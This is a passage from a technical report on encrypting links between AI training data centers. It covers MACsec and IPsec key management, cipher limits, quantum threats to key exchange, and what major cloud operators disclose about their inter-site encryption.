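Routers can also replace a CAK without losing traffic, because 802.1X requires each port to support at least two MKA sessions at once. The operator adds the new CAK at both ends while the old session continues. After starting the new session, the key server waits six seconds before distributing a SAK through it, then keeps the old session for at least six more seconds. The routers change SAKs in the same steps as before.

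A service built on MKA may still lose the link during a key change. On Azure's dedicated customer ports, the customer has to change the key separately on its own router and on Microsoft's. Microsoft warns that the link goes down while the keys differ; traffic never falls back to plaintext. Microsoft recommends a maintenance window in which the customer moves traffic to a second link and changes one link at a time.

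By contrast, Google Cloud supports up to five keys on a connection and switches between them without interruption. Both are services for customers, so they are only indirect evidence of how these companies manage links between their own data centers.

Mismatched keys can be hard to diagnose. WWT warns that MACsec may drop frames silently when the two ends disagree about keys or replay counters, and advises operators to monitor session state and dropped-frame counts. According to IEEE, if an operator accidentally gives two different CAKs the same name, each router looks up the wrong key, the authentication tags fail, and the error looks like an attack.

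### What automation has to guarantee at 20,000 links

Each CAK has to be installed on two routers, so replacing all 20,000 takes 40,000 installations. At five minutes each, this would take one engineer about 20 months. If one installation in 1,000 were wrong, about 40 links with a combined capacity of 32 Tb/s would fail.

Software is much faster, but it can also break every link at once. To prevent this, it first has to make sure that the old and new CAKs are valid at the same time for long enough. Many operators would set a start and end time for each key, which makes the change depend on the routers' clocks. Allowing for the two six-second waits,

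$$\text{overlap} \geq \text{largest clock difference} + 12 \text{ seconds}.$$

Suppose the new key becomes valid at 12:00, the old one expires at 12:01, and one router's clock is five minutes fast. That router drops the old key at 11:56 by the other router's clock, but the other doesn't accept the new key until 12:00. They have no key in common for four minutes, and the same happens on all the other links of the router with the wrong clock. A one-day overlap would make this failure very unlikely.

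The automation can install the new CAK at both ends, check that both report a working session, and only then remove the old one, so the change doesn't depend on clocks.

Routers can switch to a fallback key, a second CAK, when the main key fails. The fallback has no expiry date, so it still works if a router restarts with the wrong date and rejects all its scheduled keys. It must be as strong as the main key and different for every link. MKA messages include the name of the CAK they use, so an attacker in the path could discard the messages that name the main key and force the routers onto the fallback.

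The operator should also change keys in batches, and both ends of a link have to be in the same batch. If the first batch is 200 links and all of them fail, the network loses 1% of its capacity. *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* (Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta divides the backbone between its data centers into several parallel planes, each with its own traffic control. In such a network, the operator could change keys on one plane at a time while the others carry the traffic.

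Recovery is hardest when the management network uses the links it manages. A wrong CAK then cuts off the far router, so the controller can't correct the mistake. The router therefore needs to recover by itself, for example by returning to the previous CAK if the new one hasn't produced a working session within ten minutes. IEEE lists a similar "dead man" timer among its best practices for software upgrades. A separate management connection over another carrier's network gives engineers another way to reach the router.

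A power failure at a whole site creates the same problem if the routers need a central server to authenticate each other, because they may be able to reach it only over the links they are trying to start. 802.1X therefore calls for connections to come back even when the server is unreachable, which requires each router to keep a working CAK in storage that survives a power failure.

### How IPsec does it

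IPsec routers usually agree on keys with IKEv2, which takes four messages to set up a tunnel. The first two contain random numbers and the public values of a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a calculation that gives both routers the same secret without either sending it. In the other two, which are encrypted, the routers prove their identities with certificates or a pre-shared key and set up the first pair of security associations.

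To replace the keys, either router can propose a new pair of associations while the old pair continues to carry traffic. The responder prepares to receive on the new pair before it replies, so the proposer can start sending on it as soon as the reply arrives. The responder keeps sending on the old pair until it receives a packet on the new one or a request to delete the old one. As in MKA, neither end sends with a key that the other can't yet use.

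Routers using IKEv2 don't negotiate how long keys last. Each router applies its own limit, so both may start a replacement at the same time, and the protocol has a rule for removing the duplicate replacement.

The main security difference from MKA is in what the long-lived key does. In IKEv2 it only proves identity, and the session keys come from temporary Diffie–Hellman values that the routers delete. Someone who later steals the long-lived key can't use it to decrypt recorded traffic. This property is called forward secrecy. (A large quantum computer could defeat it by breaking the Diffie–Hellman exchange itself.)

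### How PSP does it

With PSP, sites don't have to agree on when to change keys, because each network card replaces its own master key. The card also keeps the previous master key, so if it changes the master key daily, a connection's key stays valid for 24 to 48 hours, depending on when the connection opened. After that, the receiving card can no longer calculate the connection's key, and the connection fails.

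According to the Linux kernel documentation, management software triggers a key change, and the kernel then notifies applications so they can reconnect in time. There is no standard way to exchange the connection keys, so each operator has to arrange its own.

Google gives existing connections new keys whenever the master key changes so that they don't fail, according to *Re*, a Google engineer's message to the Linux networking mailing list (Richardson, 2024). A sending card may still have packets waiting that refer to the old key, so Richardson suggests keeping that key for another minute or two.

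Changing the master key twice in a row invalidates every earlier connection key. The kernel documentation recommends this for some cards when a new operating system takes over, because the previous one may have had access to the keys. An operator who suspects that keys have been stolen could do the same, but every open connection would have to restart.

### How long a session key can safely last

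With 64-bit packet numbers, the counter on a MACsec link effectively never runs out. The cipher has a separate limit, which depends on the amount of data it encrypts.

AES turns different counter values into different outputs, so the stream of encrypted counters under one key never repeats a block. A truly random stream would eventually repeat one. An attacker who knows the plaintext can recover this stream and could, with enough data, notice that no block ever repeats. If $q$ is the number of 128-bit blocks encrypted under one key, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most about

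$$\frac{q^2}{2^{129}}.$$

A full 800 Gb/s link carries 6.25 billion blocks per second in each direction:

| Time under one key | Blocks | Distinguishing bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | $2^{34.5}$ | $2^{-60}$ |
| 1 hour | $2^{44.4}$ | $2^{-40}$ |
| 8 hours | $2^{47.4}$ | $2^{-34}$ |
| 1 day | $2^{48.9}$ | $2^{-31}$ |
| 1 year | $2^{57.5}$ | $2^{-14}$ |

These figures assume that AES has no other weakness, that no nonce repeats and that the key encrypts only one direction. If both directions are full and share a SAK, the number of blocks doubles and the bound quadruples to $2^{-29}$ for a day.

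A bound of $2^{-31}$ is about one in two billion. An attacker who succeeded would learn very little, because distinguishing the stream from random data reveals neither the key nor the gradients. Across 20,000 links with daily keys, the combined bound is about one in 117,000 per day. Hourly keys reduce it to one in 2.8 million.

Forged packets are even less of a concern. An attacker who sent 24 million forged 4 KB packets every second for a day would have about a $2^{-79}$ chance of getting one accepted, and the receiver would count trillions of failed checks.

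The standards differ in how they treat this limit. TLS 1.3 allows about 24 million full-size records under one AES-GCM key, which an 800 Gb/s link would use up in about four seconds. MKA triggers a key change when three-quarters of the packet numbers are gone. With 64-bit numbers and large packets, that takes some 18,000 years, but the bound above reaches 1 after about 130 years. The packet counter doesn't enforce the cipher limit, so the operator has to set a timer for key changes.

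Google Cloud specifies a new SAK every eight hours on connections of up to 400 Gb/s. With that interval at 400 Gb/s, the bound is $2^{-36}$. Changing keys hourly on 20,000 links of 800 Gb/s would require between five and six changes per second across the network, a small load for thousands of routers.

A more practical reason for short lifetimes is to limit the damage from a stolen SAK. On a full 800 Gb/s link, a key changed hourly protects 360 terabytes in each direction, while one changed daily protects 8.6 petabytes. But faulty hardware can drop packets at each change. A lifetime of one to eight hours is reasonable for equipment that changes keys reliably.

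### What a stolen CAK exposes

Frequent SAK changes don't protect traffic if someone steals the CAK. The thief can derive the KEK and decrypt every SAK the routers delivered under that CAK. A thief who also recorded the link's MKA messages and data can therefore read all the recorded traffic, back to the day the operator installed the CAK.

MACsec's key exchange does not provide forward secrecy when the CAK is a pre-shared key, although Hauser and colleagues credit it with this property. Deriving the CAK from certificates can provide forward secrecy if the TLS handshake uses temporary Diffie–Hellman values and the routers delete old CAKs.

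MKA is not designed to resist an attacker who has the CAK. With access to the fiber, such an attacker could sit between the routers, win the key server election on both sides, give each router a SAK, and then read or change everything that passes.

Seaman points out that the thief needs access to the link itself, because ordinary switches discard MKA messages. An operator who sends these messages to the broadcast address so that switches forward them, as Cisco's engineers did, loses some of this protection.

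Each link should have its own CAK. If all 20,000 links shared one, a single stolen router would expose the whole route. With separate CAKs, the thief could read only the links that ended at that router, and so could not read most of a checkpoint spread over thousands of links.

Hardware can make CAKs harder to steal. 802.1X forbids a router to reveal a CAK through its management interface, but software that has taken over the router may be able to read the CAK from memory. Seaman argues that when a CAK comes from an authentication exchange, neither it nor its two helper keys ever need to leave a secure partition, an isolated part of the device that does the calculations itself. The partition doesn't stop someone from using a stolen router with the keys still inside, so the operator still has to cancel that router's CAKs at the other ends of its links.

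An attacker with administrator access could add a CAK of their own choosing instead of stealing one. 802.1X therefore requires a way to stop CAKs from being created through the management interface. This setting also stops a controller from adding CAKs through that interface, so it suits networks that use certificates.

If someone steals a CAK, the operator has to deliver the replacement by a route that doesn't depend on the stolen key. MKA can distribute a new CAK under an existing one, but a thief who has the old CAK and records the exchange would learn the new one too.

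## Will recorded traffic stay secret from quantum computers?

Someone who taps an inter-site link can't read the encrypted traffic today but can store it and wait for a way to decrypt it. A large quantum computer wouldn't break AES-256, which encrypts the data, but on some links it would break the method the two ends used to agree on the key. The attacker could then recover the key and decrypt the stored traffic.

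### Recording now, decrypting later

The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later with quantum computers, *Feds* reports (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *G7 sounds alarm on quantum cyber threats* (Woollacott, 2026) calls this collection a leading concern for security agencies.

Recording a whole training run would be expensive, because the gradients for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example come to about 17 petabytes a day in both directions combined. But a site that restarts after a failure fetches the job's complete state in one 6-terabyte transfer, which fits on one hard drive. If that transfer is spread over a 100 Tb/s connection, the attacker has to tap two fiber pairs and run 125 coherent receivers. Training methods that send less data make the attacker's work easier. The 1.7 Gb/s stream that Douillard and colleagues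 simulated fits on one wavelength and adds up to 18 terabytes a day.

Recordings are at risk if

$$\text{years of secrecy needed} + \text{years until safer keys are in use} > \text{years until the attack is possible}.$$

There is no agreed figure for how long model weights need protection. Their commercial value probably falls within a few years, as newer models overtake them. But a model that could help someone build weapons or break into computers stays just as capable, so its developer may want to keep it secret for much longer. Training data can be sensitive for decades if it includes medical records or private conversations. Suppose an operator switches to safer keys at the end of 2027 and an attacker gets a quantum computer in 2035. The weights in the last vulnerable recordings would be about eight years old and perhaps commercially worthless, but a patient's records would still be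 sensitive.

### What a quantum computer would break

The best known quantum attack on AES-256 is Grover's algorithm, which searches the $2^{256}$ possible keys in about $2^{128}$ steps. At a billion steps per second, far beyond any current design, the search would take about $10^{22}$ years. A million machines working in parallel would be only a thousand times faster than one.

With 128-bit keys, the same imaginary machine would need about 580 years, and a million of them would need seven months. That is still a remote threat, but MACsec's default cipher suite uses 128-bit keys, and switching to 256-bit keys doesn't make packets any larger. The CAK also has to be 256 bits, because an attacker who finds a 128-bit CAK can decrypt the 256-bit session keys that the routers delivered under it.

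Key exchange based on elliptic curves has no such margin. Both routers start from a public point $G$ on a curve. One picks a secret number $a$ and sends $A = aG$, the other picks a secret number $b$ and sends $B = bG$, and both can then calculate the shared secret $abG$. An eavesdropper sees $A$ and $B$ but would need $a$ or $b$ to calculate $abG$, and no published method finds either in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

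Shor's algorithm finds $a$ by looking for a repeating pattern in the function

$$f(x, y) = xG + yA.$$

Because $A = aG$, the function's value stays the same when $x$ increases by $a$ and $y$ decreases by 1. A quantum computer can evaluate the function for many inputs in superposition and extract this pattern, which reveals $a$. The attacker can then calculate every session key derived from that exchange. Rekeying helps only if the routers run a fresh exchange each time, and even then it only gives the attacker more exchanges to solve.

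Elliptic-curve signatures would also fail, but an attacker can't use a forged signature to decrypt old recordings, only to impersonate a router while the routers are authenticating each other. Operators have therefore tended to replace key exchange first.

### Why pre-shared MACsec keys avoid the problem

MACsec with preshared, random 256-bit CAKs already protects recorded traffic against known quantum attacks, without any new algorithm. Two routers that start with the same CAK never run a public-key exchange. MKA uses AES to derive its helper keys and to encrypt each SAK, so Shor's algorithm does not apply.

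This protection depends on how the CAK reached the routers. If a controller sent it over a TLS or SSH connection that used only elliptic curves, an attacker who recorded that connection could use a quantum computer to recover the CAK and then decrypt all the traffic. Such a recording takes a few kilobytes. PSP depends in the same way on the channel that carries its connection keys. Operators therefore have to upgrade their management connections even if the links use only AES.

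The other weakness is the lack of forward secrecy. Anyone who later finds a CAK in a backup or a discarded router can use it to decrypt old recordings without a quantum computer. If operators replace CAKs every month and delete every copy of the old ones, a stolen CAK exposes at most a month of traffic.

### Safer key exchange for IPsec and certificates

The quickest fix for IPsec is RFC 8784, an IETF standard from 2020 that mixes a pre-shared key into IKEv2. The routers run their usual Diffie–Hellman exchange and then combine its result with the pre-shared key:

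$$\mathrm{SK}_d = \mathrm{prf}^+(\text{pre-shared key},\ \mathrm{SK}_d').$$

Here $\mathrm{SK}_d'$ is the value IKEv2 would normally use to derive traffic keys, and $\mathrm{prf}^+$ is a function that mixes the two inputs. To read a recording, an attacker must both break the exchange and have the pre-shared key. The operator must install a different random key of at least 256 bits on each pair of routers, which is as much work as distributing CAKs. The first IKEv2 messages don't get this protection, so a quantum computer could still reveal the routers' identities.

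RFC 9370, from 2023, lets IKEv2 combine up to seven additional key exchanges with the first. The session keys stay secret as long as any one of the exchanges is unbroken. Each additional exchange takes another round trip, which is 11 milliseconds over 1,100 kilometers, but the old security associations keep carrying traffic in the meantime.

ML-KEM, which NIST standardized in 2024, is the usual choice for an additional exchange. One router sends a public key, and the other uses it to encrypt a random secret and sends that back. With ML-KEM-768, the middle of three security levels, the public key is 1,184 bytes and the encrypted secret is 1,088 bytes. The ML-KEM-1024 public key is 1,568 bytes, too large for a standard 1,500-byte packet. IKEv2 can't split its first message into smaller ones, so routers send this key in a later message.

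Certificate-based MACsec can use ML-KEM in its TLS handshake. ML-KEM is now part of the TLS standards (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), but the routers and any authentication server have to support it. Certificate-based MACsec can also provide the forward secrecy that pre-shared CAKs lack. The operator has to trust ML-KEM's mathematics and the authority that issues the certificates.

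A router can also get keys from an external server. Each site has one, and the two servers hold matching keys. One router requests a key from its server and sends the key's identifier to the other router, which uses it to request the same key from its own server. Because the keys come from outside the router's software, an operator can change their source without replacing routers. But the operator has to trust both servers, the connection from each server to its router, and whatever method the servers use to share keys.

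### The dispute over quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) can supply keys to such servers. In its best-known form, the sender encodes random bits in single photons, using one of two settings for each. The receiver measures each photon with a randomly chosen setting. The two then compare settings over an ordinary connection and keep the bits for which the settings matched. An eavesdropper has to guess the settings too, and wrong guesses disturb the photons. Intercepting and resending every photon would make about a quarter of the kept bits wrong, so the sender and receiver would notice the errors and discard the key.

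Supporters, including equipment makers and the European Union, value this security because it doesn't depend on a hard mathematical problem. A recording of the ordinary connection won't help an eavesdropper who later gets a quantum computer, because the eavesdropper would have needed to measure the photons as they passed.

The NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have long advised against relying on quantum key distribution (QKD) for government secrets. The NSA objects that QKD doesn't authenticate the two ends, so they still need a pre-shared key or signatures. QKD also requires special equipment, is hard to validate and lets an eavesdropper stop the supply of keys by disturbing the photons.

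The NSA's objection to relays is especially relevant to long links. Ordinary fiber loses about 99% of photons over 100 kilometers, and an optical amplifier would destroy the quantum signal. Over 1,100 kilometers, a source sending a billion photons per second would deliver about one every 300,000 years. Laboratory experiments with a newer variant have passed 1,000 kilometers, but at far less than one bit per second. Commercial networks instead use relays that receive a key, hold it in readable form and send it on. With a relay every 100 kilometers, ten buildings along the route would hold the keys. Many would be unattended huts, and encryption is meant to protect the traffic even if someone breaks into one.

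Even with QKD, the secrecy of the data still depends on mathematical assumptions. QKD is far too slow to supply a key bit for every data bit at 800 Gb/s, so the link still uses AES-256. A random pre-shared CAK relies on the same cipher and costs almost nothing. QKD's advantage over a pre-shared CAK is forward secrecy, which ML-KEM can also provide over any distance. For an AI operator, QKD is hard to justify except as an extra key source on a short route without relays.

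### A laboratory test of quantum-secure MACsec

An experiment whose researchers came from Eindhoven University of Technology, the Complutense University of Madrid and NVIDIA combined all three kinds of key exchange on one MACsec link. It is the same test in which Cano Aguilera and colleagues measured the cost of MACsec in software and in network cards. An Ethernet switch connected the two servers' cards, which got their keys as follows:

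1. The cards ran a modified TLS handshake, in which they authenticated each other with both an elliptic-curve signature and Dilithium, the algorithm behind NIST's ML-DSA signature standard.
2. They combined secrets from an elliptic-curve exchange, from Kyber (the algorithm behind ML-KEM) and from QKD. A standard interface for key servers supplied the QKD key.
3. They derived the CAK and its name from the combined secret.
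4. MKA then delivered an AES-256 session key in the usual way, and the cards encrypted the traffic with it.

An attacker would have to defeat all three sources to recover the CAK. With the largest packets, the link reached 196 Gb/s.

The new key exchange has little to do with the speed. Once the cards have a SAK, they run the same AES-GCM calculation wherever the CAK came from, so a CAK typed in by an engineer should give the same throughput. The experiment provides evidence that MKA can use a CAK from a combined exchange without changes to the encryption hardware. It doesn't establish how the system would perform on a long route, because Cano Aguilera and colleagues don't give the fiber length or rekey interval, or describe the QKD equipment. They consider QKD less suitable for cloud and computing clusters because of its limited range and difficult integration.

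### What makers mean by "post-quantum" encryption

Cisco (2025) advertises its 8223 router, which uses the P200 chip, as offering "line-rate encryption using post-quantum resilient algorithms". The announcement names neither the cipher nor the key exchange. AES-256 alone would fit the description, so it could apply to a router that uses elliptic curves for key exchange.

The router's circuits encrypt billions of AES blocks per second to keep up with the line rate, but the quantum-resistant key exchange runs in software, perhaps once an hour. An ML-KEM-1024 exchange uses 3,136 bytes, which an 800 Gb/s port sends in 31 nanoseconds. Older routers with AES-256 circuits may therefore need only new software to become quantum-resistant.

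The terms used for network services are equally broad. The equipment maker Ciena surveyed 1,200 people at service providers, and 51% said their companies had launched "quantum-safe" encryption or expected to within 12 months. The term covered both links protected by QKD and managed services that were "PQC-ready", meaning ready for post-quantum cryptography (Lagonsin, 2026, *Ciena survey*).

A buyer can ask for an exact standard, such as the NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite, which requires AES-256 and ML-KEM-1024. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The buyer also needs to know how the router protects its management connections and verifies software updates.

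### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM hides a secret $s$ in a set of equations. Its public key contains a table of numbers $A$ and the list

$$b = As + e \pmod{3329},$$

where $e$ consists of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could solve for $s$ with ordinary algebra. With them, the problem amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. To keep the keys small, ML-KEM builds $A$ from blocks with a repeating structure, so that 256 numbers determine all 65,536 entries of a block.

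On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits this kind of structure. For a fixed number of blocks, its running time grows as $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the block size. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. However, the formula hides enormous constants, so the attack needs far more operations than the $2^{64}$ obtained by putting $n = 256$ into $n^{\log_2 n}$. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks need.

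ML-KEM's stronger versions use more blocks but keep each block at 256, so they also don't grow in the way that would favor the attack. Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers, and none on lattices without the special structure. The review group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. These attacks build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are.

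The review group expects the quantum attack to improve soon, though it is unclear whether improvements will ever make ML-KEM easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's key exchange with far fewer resources than it would need to break ML-KEM. In a statement on December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the move. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC considers the attack beyond "any realistic future computer". Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, advises existing users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is the greater risk.

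Two of the review group's recommendations are easy to follow on inter-site links. The first is to use the highest security level, ML-KEM-1024, which adds only 864 bytes per exchange compared with ML-KEM-768. The second is to combine methods with different mathematical foundations. A common combination, elliptic curves plus ML-KEM, is only as strong as ML-KEM against a quantum computer. Adding a pre-shared key through RFC 8784 gives the link a defense that doesn't depend on elliptic curves or ML-KEM.

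### The warnings about cryptography in current use

On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. It suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change.

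The discovery is separate from the lattice papers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that their unreleased models found the weaknesses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies won't publish their methods and plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. A security newsletter, BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, adds that the companies consider NIST's post-quantum standards unaffected. It also reports that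 on March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve.

Outside experts can only guess at the details. According to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reads the NSA's guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves may be broken. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London lists three possibilities: a new attack on RSA, Diffie–Hellman or elliptic curves; a more efficient quantum attack on them; or better error correction for quantum computers. He considers the first fairly serious if the attack runs efficiently on ordinary computers.

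No official has suggested that AES is affected. The table shows whether recorded traffic stays secret if each event happens on its own:

| Key agreement | Large quantum computer | Ordinary computers break elliptic curves | Quantum computer also breaks ML-KEM | Long-lived key stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec with a random pre-shared CAK | Secret | Secret | Secret | Readable |
| IKEv2 with elliptic curves only | Readable | Readable | Readable | Secret |
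| IKEv2 with elliptic curves and ML-KEM | Secret | Secret | Readable | Secret |
| IKEv2 with elliptic curves and a pre-shared key | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| IKEv2 with all three | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |

An elliptic-curve key exchange combined with a pre-shared key would still fail against an attacker who had a quantum computer and had stolen the pre-shared key. If the routers also use ML-KEM, the attacker has to break that as well.

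The warnings matter most for IPsec links that use only elliptic curves, because attackers might read recorded traffic years earlier than expected. An operator can first add pre-shared keys to these links, if the routers support RFC 8784, then add ML-KEM as software becomes available. An attack that worked on ordinary computers would also make it urgent to replace signatures. An attacker who could forge a router's certificate could pose as that router on a live link, and one who could forge a software signature could install code on the router itself, where the traffic is decrypted.

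## What do AI operators say they encrypt?

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle all say they encrypt traffic between their data centers, but only Meta has said so about a network built for AI training. The others describe their cloud networks in general, mostly in documents for customers, so outsiders have to infer whether the same protection covers a training job.

### Meta

Meta's Prometheus cluster spans several data center buildings in one region. A layer of large switches, which Meta calls backend aggregation, connects the buildings' networks to each other and to other regions. Meta secures the links between these switches with MACsec, including those that carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions.

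Each switch is a modular chassis with up to 432 ports of 800 Gb/s. Carrying 16 petabits per second takes 20,000 links, which would fill at least 47 chassis in each region, and 48 petabits per second would fill at least 139. MACsec ends in these chassis, so all of them handle gradients unencrypted.

Meta's one-sentence disclosure leaves out the cipher, the key length, how the switches get their keys and what happens when key agreement fails. It covers only the connections between aggregation switches. Meta hasn't said whether it encrypts the links from each building up to the aggregation layer, even where they leave a building.

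Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025) describes the fiber between AI sites in detail but does not mention encryption. The capacity between a single pair of these sites is twice that of the global backbone Meta had built over the previous ten years.

*OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) reports that Meta has built regional backbones for longer distances using SRv6. SRv6 steers a packet by listing points on its route in the IP header. Routers have to read that header, so if Meta protected such a route with MACsec alone, every router along it would handle plaintext. The sentence about MACsec concerns the aggregation layer and doesn't show how Meta protects these backbones.

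### Microsoft

According to Microsoft's *Encryption overview*, MACsec is on by default for all Azure traffic within a region or between regions. An older Microsoft page, *Double encryption*, also contains the claim that MACsec adds no measurable delay, which an employee made in a 2023 reply to Vaidya. The current overview no longer includes that claim.

Microsoft's AI training sites, which it calls Fairwater, have their own long-distance network, the AI WAN. It uses 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some new and some bought years earlier for other purposes. Neither the source for these details nor Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, which describes the network's design, mentions encryption.

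The general Azure policy may cover the AI WAN, because Microsoft presents the Fairwater sites as part of Azure. But the policy begins by referring to "Azure customer traffic", and the AI WAN also serves Microsoft's own AI Superintelligence Team. Microsoft probably gives its most valuable traffic at least as much protection as an ordinary customer gets by default, but it doesn't confirm this in these descriptions.

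Microsoft counts TLS as a second layer of encryption for data in transit. TLS wouldn't protect a training job that uses RoCE, because RoCE can't run over it. Unless Microsoft has added something else, MACsec would be the only layer protecting that job's gradients.

Microsoft's *Define network encryption requirements* says that traffic over ExpressRoute private peering, a private connection between a customer's own buildings and Azure, isn't encrypted by default. The customer has to add IPsec, or MACsec on a dedicated port.

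### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published the most about how its layers of encryption fit together. Each AWS region contains several availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. According to AWS's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls*, optical-layer encryption and MACsec protect traffic between zones and between regions whenever it leaves AWS's secured facilities, and customers don't have to turn them on.

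AWS adds a second layer of encryption when customers connect their private networks in different regions through VPC Peering, Transit Gateway Peering or Cloud WAN. It encrypts this traffic with AES-256 in its virtual network before the traffic leaves the building, so an attacker on the fiber would have to defeat both layers. AWS manages the keys for the second layer but doesn't name the key exchange or say whether the two layers use separate key systems.

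A third kind of encryption runs in AWS's Nitro cards, which handle networking for its servers. The cards encrypt traffic between two virtual machines with 256-bit keys if both machines run on suitable hardware. AWS claims this doesn't affect network performance.

In its account, AWS doesn't say which links use optical-layer encryption and which use MACsec, or whether the equipment authenticates the data in both cases. It also doesn't discuss training clusters there. For AWS Interconnect, a service that links customers to AWS through partner companies, AWS says customer traffic flows only while the MACsec session is active. It doesn't say this about the links between its own data centers.

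### Google

Like AWS, Google can encrypt traffic in the network card, using its PSP protocol both within and between its data centers. Connections between Google's services use ALTS, a system in which the two services prove their identities and agree on a key. ALTS uses PSP for encryption wherever a suitable network card is available and otherwise encrypts in software.

ALTS combines an elliptic-curve key exchange with a quantum-resistant one, and supports algorithms including ML-KEM. It then encrypts with AES-128-GCM by default, which falls short of the AES-256 that the NSA's CNSA 2.0 suite requires.

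Google's encryption paper excludes the accelerator interconnects ICI, which connects Google's own TPU chips, and NVLink, which connects NVIDIA's GPUs. In it, Google treats them as separate networks and doesn't say whether they have their own encryption. The exclusion matters mainly if an attacker is inside a site, because these interconnects join chips within one supercomputer. Gradients bound for another site have to leave them and cross the ordinary network, where PSP could protect them. Google doesn't say whether its training traffic uses PSP there.

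The paper is from April 2025 and covers customer data in Google Cloud, so it is weak evidence about how Google trains its own models today. It doesn't mention MACsec or optical-layer encryption on the fiber between Google's sites. If PSP is the only encryption on that fiber, an eavesdropper can see the addresses of individual machines.

### Oracle, smaller providers and tenants

Oracle says in *The OCI backbone*, and again in its announcement of MACsec for customer connections, that it uses MACsec to encrypt all traffic that crosses the network between its cloud regions. Oracle's *Regions and Availability Domains* says that traffic between data centers in the same region is also encrypted, but does not name the method.

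Oracle also says that if its whole backbone fails, traffic between public IP addresses falls back to the internet, where Oracle's MACsec no longer covers it. Traffic between private addresses stops instead. A customer who needs encryption more than availability should therefore use private addresses or encrypt the data before sending it.

xAI, the cloud provider CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published similar statements about links between their training sites. OpenAI's position is partly that of a tenant, since Microsoft lists it among the users of the AI WAN. A tenant can rely on the provider's policy, ask for contract terms and evidence, or encrypt the traffic itself. For RoCE, encrypting it means IPsec in the network cards, and the provider has to supply cards that support this at full speed.

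A smaller provider may not control either the buildings or the fiber. Lagonsin reports that WhiteFiber's two sites are in QTS data centers, connected by dark fiber (fiber leased without transmission equipment) from Zayo. The QTS buildings have a HITRUST security certification, but this doesn't establish whether anyone encrypts traffic on the fiber between them.

The disclosures differ most in how much they reveal about keys:

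| Operator | Method between data centers | AES key length | Key agreement | Statement names an AI training network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | MACsec | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Microsoft | MACsec | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Amazon | Optical-layer encryption and MACsec, plus a virtual-network layer between some regions | 256 bits | Managed by AWS, protocol not named | No |
| Google | PSP and ALTS | 128 bits by default | Elliptic curves and a quantum-resistant exchange | No |
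| Oracle | MACsec | Not stated | Not stated | No |

### Where each operator draws the boundary

Most of these policies apply only when traffic leaves an area the operator controls, so the definition of that area determines which cables get encryption.

Within a region, AWS applies physical-layer encryption to traffic between customers' private networks only on links outside its physical control. AWS (2025) promises to encrypt all traffic between data centers "before the traffic leaves our secure facilities". These statements are consistent if a secure facility can contain more than one building. AWS could then send plaintext over a cable between two halls behind the same fence, but would have to encrypt traffic on even a shorter cable under a public road.

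Microsoft's definition is harder to interpret. Its policy covers traffic "outside physical boundaries not controlled by Microsoft". This presumably means traffic outside the boundaries Microsoft does control, although the literal meaning is the reverse. Some versions add "or on behalf of Microsoft", which suggests that a building run by a contractor counts as inside those boundaries. If so, the policy might not require encryption on a cable that stays within a landlord's campus, even though the landlord's staff could reach it.

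Meta and Oracle instead define coverage by network equipment or location. Their definitions are easier to check against a network diagram, but they can leave out a cable that crosses public ground without joining two aggregation switches or two regions. Google's use of PSP within its data centers avoids much of this problem because the network card encrypts packets before they reach any boundary.

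US rules for classified information also allow plaintext inside a physically protected area. Under the NIST control that STIGViewer reproduces, a cable can carry unencrypted classified information if it is part of a protected distribution system, which must have adequate physical, electrical, electromagnetic and acoustic safeguards along the cable and at its terminals. In their statements, the operators describe no such safeguards for the cables they leave unencrypted.

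### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

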